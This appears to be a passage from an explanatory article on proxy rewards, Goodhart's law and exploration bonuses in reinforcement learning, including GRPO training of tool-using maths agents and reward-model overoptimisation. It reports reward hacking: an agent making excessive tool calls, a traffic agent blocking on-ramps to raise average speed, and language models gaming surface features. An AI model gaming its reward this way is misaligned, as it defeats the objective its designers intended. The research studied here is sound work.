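# Proxy rewards and performance metrics in reinforcement learning: how exploration can be stopped too early

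## Rewards, exploration and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more likely. Researchers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better, so designers often give it a temporary bonus for exploring and withdraw the bonus once some measure of progress is high enough. Both the bonus and the measure are proxies, measurable quantities that designers use in place of the intended objective. The intended objective is what they want the agent to achieve, whether or not the reward captures it. When a proxy does not match the intended objective, exploration can end before the agent has learned a better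 way to do its task.

Qin, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents at the Chinese company Tencent to solve competition mathematics with the help of a code interpreter. Their paper, *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, calls the training method SPEAR. The agent reasons in text and can write a short Python program at any point. The interpreter then returns the program's output or an error message. The training set held 17,000 olympiad-level problems, each with an integer answer so that a simple program could check the result.

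### Policies, rollouts and returns

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the mathematics agent, the policy is a neural network. The situation is the problem plus everything the agent has written and the interpreter has returned so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A rollout is one complete attempt by the current policy, from the problem statement to the final answer. A checker then gives the outcome reward, which in SPEAR is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise.

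The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on the later ones. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35. Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce. Discounting matters little for the mathematics agent, because the checker gives a single reward at the end and the training method described below gives every token in the rollout equal credit.

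Exploration is necessary because expected return depends on what the agent can currently do. An action can look bad because it is bad, or because the agent has not yet learned to do it well. On the 2024 paper of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model Qwen3-32B scored 68.5% when it reasoned in text alone, but only 31.1% when Qin and colleagues gave it a code interpreter without further training. After reinforcement learning with the interpreter, under the same length limit, it scored 81.8%. The untrained model could also reach 81.4% in text alone with more than twice the length limit, so the interpreter was not the only route to a high score. But anyone judging by the early results would have dropped the interpreter before the model learned to use it well. Exploitation means choosing the action with the best record so far, while exploration means spending some attempts on actions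 with a worse record, or none, to find out how good they could become.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, score the results and shift the network's parameters so that the actions in good rollouts become more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the update for most methods of this family as an average of terms of the form

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

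where $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more probable. The coefficient sets the size of the move, and a negative coefficient reverses it.

The raw reward is a poor coefficient for the update because, if every rollout earned a positive reward, the update would make even the bad ones more likely. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on the problem, and call the difference the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the baseline, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not need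 this second network.

GRPO has the policy attempt each problem several times (64 in the original work, 16 in SPEAR's mathematics runs), and a checker scores each attempt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token in the attempt. The update makes tokens more probable if their attempt scored above the mean and less probable if it scored below. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. SPEAR sets the limits at 20% downwards and 28% upwards, and the higher upper limit helps rare tokens become more probable.

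In a group of four rollouts, for example, two might use text alone and two might use the interpreter. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, right answer | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Text only, wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
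| Program crashes, wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Program prints nothing, wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.75, so the variance is 0.75/4 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Dividing the deviations, 0.75 and −0.25, by 0.433 gives the last column.

Both attempts at coding get a negative advantage. GRPO applies it to all their tokens, including the ones that began the program, so the update makes coding itself less likely even though the fault in the last rollout was a forgotten print statement. Qin and colleagues saw this happen when they gave no extra reward for tool use. After repeated errors such as missing imports and undefined variables, their agent stopped writing code and went back to reasoning in text.

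If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the problem. GRPO thus has no direct way to reinforce a solution that the policy never samples. *OR Else* (2026) points out that how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. One success among sixteen, for example, would have an advantage of 3.87. SPEAR omits the division for this reason, but others keep it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also trains a mathematics agent to use tools.

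### Entropy, bonuses and schedules

Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over its actions. For a single choice it is $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$. Four equally likely options give an entropy of 1.39 (in natural logarithms), while one option at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17. At 0.17 the agent still tries the alternatives occasionally, but perhaps too rarely to learn them. Settling on an inferior policy for this reason is called premature convergence. High entropy does not guarantee useful exploration either. Qin and colleagues report that agents working over many turns can become steadily more random as unfamiliar tool output accumulates in their context, and that training then becomes unstable.

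A more targeted remedy is an exploration bonus, extra reward for behaviour that designers expect to gather information. Some bonuses pay for reaching situations that the agent has rarely visited, others for situations that it predicts badly. SPEAR pays for calls to tools, a tool-call reward. Apart from a small payment for correct formatting, the total is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \, R_{\text{tool-call}}$$

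and the weight $\mu$ changes during training. The rule that changes it is the schedule. SPEAR's schedule follows the step count: $\mu$ starts at 1, falls along a cosine curve through 0.5 at step 100, and reaches 0 at step 200. A performance gate is a schedule that follows results instead. It might, for instance, end the bonus when the success rate, the share of rollouts that the checker accepts, reaches 60%. The gate has an obvious attraction, since a fast learner would not have to wait for the clock and a slow one would not lose its bonus too soon. It also makes the course of training depend on whether the success rate means what the designers take it to mean.

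### Goodhart's law

Doubts about using a measure to guide decisions are much older than language models, and the best-known statement of them comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for relying on interest rates instead of direct controls on lending, which ended in 1971. Over the next two years the stock of money grew far faster than the relation implied. Goodhart attributed much of this to the policy change itself, because banks that were now free to compete began to offer much more attractive deposits.

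In a paper on British monetary management, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976 with the proceedings of a 1975 conference in Sydney. Other writers later gave the law its more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity need not be spurious. Steele's example is wedding rings. Their sales may well predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted those sales would not slow population growth, since couples can marry and have children without rings.

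*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to raise it. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is luck. The mathematics checker checks only the final integer, so some of the rollouts it accepts are lucky guesses, and GRPO reinforces the guessing along with the sound reasoning.

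In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range. Calling the interpreter helps an agent that rarely uses it. However, when Qin and colleagues rewarded calls at a constant rate, the agent came to make so many that it ran out of room before it could submit an answer, and accuracy fell.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned reward may come to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

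The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law needs a second party whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An agent rewarded for each tool call could likewise submit pointless programs, and SPEAR caps the tool-call reward partly to prevent this. It is debatable whether a trained policy has aims as a cobra breeder does, but the effect can appear as long as the incentive rewards something the designers did not consider.

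The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and identifying them does little to predict how bad the outcome will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal in some cases and harmful in others.

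### Rewards and control metrics

A proxy can enter training as a reward. Training then moves the agent's parameters directly towards whatever raises the proxy, and all four variants of Goodhart's law clearly apply. A proxy can also enter as a control metric, a number that designers or their software use to decide whether to change the training, for example by lowering the exploration bonus, moving to harder problems or stopping the run. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "metric" for a measure that somebody uses to make decisions. Goodhart's own case involved a control metric. The Bank of England relied on a relation involving the demand for money when it chose a policy, and the policy changed the behaviour behind that relation, even though the Bank paid nobody to change it.

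A control metric can mislead even if the agent never receives a reward for it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 test problems can be solved by reasoning in text alone, another 25 require the interpreter, and the designers set a performance gate at 60%. An agent that is good at reasoning in text but still bad at writing code reaches the gate and loses its bonus. From then on its programs mostly fail, the arithmetic of the four rollouts applies, and the agent may never learn to solve the 25 problems. The success rate was accurate, but the designers wrongly took it as a sign that the agent had finished learning to use the tool.

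The two roles are not fully separate. The success rate on the training problems is close to an average of the outcome reward, so training pushes it up by design. Designers also apply selection pressure when they try many schedules and keep the run with the best figures. And one quantity can fill both roles, as when the number of tool calls earns a bonus and serves as the evidence that the agent is exploring.

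### Two meanings of early stopping

"Early stopping" usually means ending optimisation, when the designers stop updating the policy and keep it as it is. Karwowski and colleagues propose such a rule for imperfect rewards. It uses the geometry of the set of possible policies to stop before performance on the true objective begins to fall. Stopping in this sense limits optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards the highest reward.

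The incentive to explore can also end while optimisation continues. SPEAR's mathematics runs last 300 steps, but the tool-call reward is gone by step 200, so the last hundred steps of updates include no reward for using the interpreter. Some exploration survives because the policy still samples its tokens at random, but it now tries each option only as often as that option's current probability allows. This does no harm and removes a distraction if the agent has already mastered the tool. Otherwise, each further update can make tool use rarer, and a longer run may leave the agent less likely to discover what it missed.

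## Why optimising a flawed reward can help at first and then harm

Goodhart's law, as usually worded, doesn't specify how long a measure stays useful once optimisation begins. Karwowski and colleagues address this question for reinforcement learning by comparing the proxy reward used in training with the true reward, a reward function that would capture the intended objective exactly. Designers can rarely write the true reward down, but theorists can assume one and study how much of it the agent earns as training raises the proxy. Often both rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

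### Policies as points

The explanation starts from the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

A policy thus becomes a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Its expected return under a reward function $R$ is

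$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a) \, R(s,a)$$

The formula groups rewards by where the agent earns them instead of when. If the agent makes a tool call 0.8 times per rollout on average and each call earns a reward of 3, the call adds 2.4 to the return. The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, like the height of a tilted plane above a map. The return is not usually linear in the action probabilities, because an early action changes which states the agent meets later.

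A list of numbers can represent a policy's discounted visits only if it meets two conditions. No entry can be negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the discounted flow into it from earlier states. With finitely many states and actions, these conditions are a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. Their solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, like a polygon or a cube. The corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A policy reaches a flat side when the probability of some action falls to zero.

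### The turn at the boundary

To see how the shape matters, suppose that every rollout of a tool-using agent contains two problems, one that needs a long calculation and one that does not, and that there is no discounting. The agent calls the interpreter with probability $x$ on the first problem and $y$ on the second. The occupancy measure has four entries ($x$, $1-x$, $y$ and $1-y$), but $x$ and $y$ determine all four, so the possible policies form a unit square.

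The proxy reward is 3 for a call on the long calculation and 1 for a call on the other problem, so the proxy return is $3x + y$. The true reward for the first call is also 3, but the true reward for the second is $-1$ because that call uses up room the agent needs for its answer. The true return is therefore $3x - y$.

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From the centre of the square, that direction is three units right for every unit up.

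| Position on the path | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Right-hand edge | 1.00 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Top right corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

On the first leg, the agent makes more calls of both kinds, and the useful ones outweigh the harmful ones, so the true return rises. At the right-hand edge, $x$ has reached its maximum. The agent can then raise the proxy only by moving straight up, towards more harmful calls, so the true return falls. The path never goes near the bottom right corner, where the best policy under the true reward has a return of 3.

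Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as an angle, after projecting each reward onto the directions in which the occupancy measure can move. The projection removes anything that a change of policy can't affect, such as a constant added to every reward. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. In the example it is 36.9°. If the angle is below 90°, the true reward must rise while the path is inside the polytope. At a boundary, the true reward can fall only if this angle exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that boundary, which is 18.4° in the example. If the second call had been worth +0.5 instead of −1, the true reward would have risen on both legs.

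In a larger problem, the path meets one boundary after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg to the next. Later legs therefore run closer to a right angle with the proxy, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation pressure grows. Practical training algorithms follow steepest ascent only roughly, so the argument describes their tendency, not their exact path.

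### How often the true reward falls

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of decision problems small enough to solve numerically. Some were gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a board of up to 14 by 14 squares. Others were gridworlds with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent on a neighbouring square had a 50% chance of slipping off. The rest had either random transitions between up to 512 states or states arranged in a tree. For each problem, the researchers drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

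They varied the optimisation pressure without long training runs. For each proxy, they computed the best policy for an agent that also receives an entropy bonus, then repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bonuses. A smaller bonus means more pressure, and the usual decline of policy entropy during training has a similar effect. A second way of varying the pressure gave much the same results.

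Their measure of harm, the normalised drop height, rescales the true return so that the worst possible policy has 0 and the best has 1, then subtracts the final value from the peak. In the example with two problems, the true return can range from −1 to 3, so the fall from 2.33 to 2.00 is a normalised drop of 0.08. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

That percentage depends on how the researchers sampled their problems, and a mixture of random numbers is not much like a carefully designed reward. It does show that a drop is neither rare nor inevitable. In further tests by Karwowski and colleagues, proxies at a wider angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks. The size of the problem, measured by its number of states, made no significant difference, at least within the range they could compute.

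### A rule for stopping, and its price

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It ends training at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta) \, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

Here $R_1$ is the proxy and $M R_1$ is its projection. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in the policy's occupancy measure. It equals the length of the projected proxy times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. Once that angle exceeds $90° - \theta$, some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy is at more than 90° to the step, so the step would lower the return under that reward.

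In the example, $\sin(36.9°)$ is 0.6 and the proxy's length is 3.16, so the threshold is 1.90. (Measuring distance in all four coordinates would rescale both sides equally.) The proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance on the first leg but only 1.00 on the second, so the rule stops training at the right-hand edge, where the true return peaks for this path. The rule depends on how quickly the proxy rises relative to the change in behaviour, whereas a performance gate depends on the level a metric has reached, and a level of 3.67 out of 4 does not show whether the next step will help.

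In the tests, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but it also prevented much of the gain that further training would have produced. The losses below are for the method with the entropy bonus, as percentages of the true reward.

| Type of problem | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path to the goal | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with rewards at the end states | 29% | 21% |
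| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The losses arise because the rule stops as soon as another step would reduce the return under the least favourable true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, even if the step would increase it under almost all the others. Suppose again that the second tool call is really worth +0.5. The true reward is then only 9° from the proxy, but designers who allow for 36.9° will still stop at the edge, with a true return of 3.33 instead of 3.50.

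Underestimating $\theta$ is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the designers in the original example believed the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.82, the second leg would pass the test and training would continue to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case a wrong limit is as harmful as having no rule. An overestimate still prevents harm, but training may stop sooner than it needs to.

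In the experiments, the researchers knew the true reward and could supply the correct angle between it and the proxy. In other settings, someone has to estimate that angle, for instance by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Occupancy measures are also hard to work with for a language model, because its states are all the texts it might have read or written so far, which are too many to list. The rule may be more useful for deciding when to collect more information than for deciding when to stop for good. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses when the test fails, improves the proxy with new evidence about the true reward, and then resumes. If the evidence becomes accurate enough, the procedure ends at the best policy.

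### Whether a proxy can be safe at any pressure

Stopping rules would be unnecessary if raising the proxy return could never lower the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the first function but lower on the second. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the return on one function can never lower the return on the other.

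One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, with nothing in between. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean.

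The safe case no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else earns 0.6 a day under both the first proxy and the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day, the proxy return drops to 0.5 while the true return rises to 1.5. This problem is general because returns are linear, so the two returns can be drawn as planes above the polytope. Unless both planes rise in the same direction or one is flat, some direction leads up on one and down on the other, and a small step in that direction is always possible from inside the polytope. Over all stochastic policies, then, if neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

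Other unhackable proxies become possible again when the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, for which even a finite set of policies does not guarantee safety.

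These theorems concern only whether a harmful change of policy exists, not whether training would produce it. Nearly every proxy in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments was hackable in this sense, yet fewer than a fifth produced a drop in true reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

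### Learned rewards in language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall came from language models, before the geometric account existed. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because human judgements are expensive, the OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies.

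The researchers plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They tested reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gains in gold score fitted two simple curves:

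$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The study also found that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law could not explain the decline by itself, because independent, normally distributed noise would shrink the gains but never reverse them.

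How far to optimise should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out this relation. In their model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the designers allow. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks harm.

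Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Under either form, the returns to data diminish quickly. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. In these tests, the researchers selected or reweighted answers that the initial model had already produced. They left testing the law on a policy that training changes to future work.

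### Staying close to a known policy

Developers commonly limit the harm by penalising the policy for KL divergence from the initial policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this penalty worked much like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller divergence, but its gold score at any given divergence did not improve. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

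Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a reason for such penalties and propose a stronger penalty. They consider unhackability too strict to describe the proxies people use. Designers choose a proxy because it matches the goal for familiar behaviour, so Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true return below that of the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. An agent that optimised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved fast while the others waited indefinitely.

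They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true return:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta J$ is a gain over the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the old one. Maximising the proxy minus a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ raises the bound, and if the bound rises above zero, the true return must have improved.

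The table gives the true returns Laidlaw and colleagues obtained in five settings. Higher returns are better in all five. For the language model, the true return is the score from a larger reward model.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
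| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimisation without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every setting. In the insulin simulator, penalising changes in the actions was not enough, because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties' results was smaller than the KL penalty's variation between runs. The table also makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, and designers cannot normally observe the true return.

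A penalty of this kind can discourage exploration of new behaviour, even when that behaviour is excellent, because the base policy's experience contains too little evidence about it. Suppose that a base policy uses a tool in a new way in 0.1% of its steps, and training raises the share to 10% while scaling everything else down equally. The chi-squared divergence is then about 9.8. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy return would have to rise by about 1.4 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

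Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the method of Laidlaw and colleagues still relies on one particular proxy. Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five environments, it gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method. Its guarantee still depends on the base policy, because a correlation measured on that policy's behaviour does not limit the rewards for actions the policy never takes.

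### Rare errors and other curves

One explanation for the fall is that optimisation reaches the boundary of a polytope. Another is that the proxy contains very large errors, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the effect of these errors depends on how common they are relative to extreme values of the goal. Both explanations can be true, but the second may matter more for language models, which can produce so many different answers that the proxy is likely to score a few of them far too highly.

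A KL penalty can also fail when the proxy's errors are large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a proof that, when these errors have a heavy enough tail, some policies combine a very high proxy reward with a small penalty and a low true reward. For example, if an answer has a probability of one in a million under the initial policy, raising it to one in a hundred produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. If the reward model scores this answer 1,000 points too high, the increase in probability adds 10 points to the average proxy reward.

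Making an agent more capable can have the same effect as optimising a flawed reward harder. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, flawed objective provably causes a catastrophe. Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

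Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but ranks every output correctly, so selecting the output with the highest proxy reward cannot do harm. It also lists other patterns that theorists have derived for selection among sampled answers, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement.

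*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case with no early gain in the true reward. The proxy rewarded surface features of a language model's legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. The surface features changed as intended, but the answers did not become more correct. Stopping this run sooner would have saved computing time, but the true reward had no peak to preserve.

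## How an exploration bonus changes what the agent is trained to do

A reward model is an attempt to measure the intended objective, even if a flawed one. An exploration bonus makes no such attempt, but for as long as it lasts the agent trains on the sum

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. The training algorithm raises the expected return of the sum and has no record of which part was a temporary aid. If $\beta$ is large enough, the best policy for the sum gives up task reward to collect more of the bonus. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, a fixed bonus turns the training reward away from the task reward by an angle that grows with $\beta$.

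### Why designers accept the risk

Some rewards are too rare to find by luck. If a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, with four options at each step, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The same happens to a GRPO agent when all its rollouts on a problem fail.

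The standard test of this difficulty is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches rooms full of traps. Even under the best policy, hundreds of steps can pass between rewards (*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Most published agents scored close to zero when Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues tried the game in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). Their agent, which received a bonus for novelty, learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues used a different bonus to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

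A smaller experiment shows that an exploration bonus can help an agent learn a task but leave it with a slightly longer route. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. At a discount factor of 0.995, the agent without a bonus never learned the task, while agents with a bonus for rarely visited states finished in about 60 steps. At 0.99, the agent without a bonus took twice as long to learn but ended with slightly shorter routes, averaging 35.9 steps against 37.3 with the bonus.

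### Visit counts and the price of waiting

The simplest novelty bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state or tried an action there. It uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Suppose an agent can finish a task at any time for a reward of 1, or wait one step and collect an exploration bonus. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting one step reduces the value of finishing from 1 to 0.95. If each step of waiting gives a constant bonus of 0.1, the agent always gains more from waiting another step than it loses by delaying. An agent that waits forever never finishes the task, but it collects $0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$, twice what it would get for finishing at once.

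With a bonus of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$, the first four visits earn 0.100, 0.071, 0.058 and 0.050. The fourth bonus equals the reward lost by waiting, so the agent has no reason to wait beyond the third. Its total return is then about 1.08, of which the task contributes 0.86. For a bonus weight $\beta$, waiting stops being worthwhile at visit number $(\beta/0.05)^2$. Doubling the weight to 0.2 moves that point to the 16th visit, and a weight of 1 moves it to the 400th. The count must also carry over from one rollout to the next. If it restarts each time, the agent will wait three steps in every rollout, however long training lasts.

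A bonus that fades faster would interfere less. With a bonus of $0.1/N$, waiting stops being worthwhile at the second visit. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that bonuses shrinking as $1/N$ can also speed up learning when the agent explores first and receives its reward function afterwards. But Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm with bonuses this small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour when the agent must earn reward while it explores.

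Counting also fails when states almost never repeat exactly, as with the images in a video game. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model that assigns a probability $\rho$ to each screen, and check how far that probability would rise, to $\rho'$, if the model saw the screen once more:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more would raise the model's probability for it from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1, the same as for a screen seen once in 100 observations. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so it gets a high pseudo-count. An agent can still collect this bonus by visiting new screens unrelated to the task.

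### Prediction error and the noisy television

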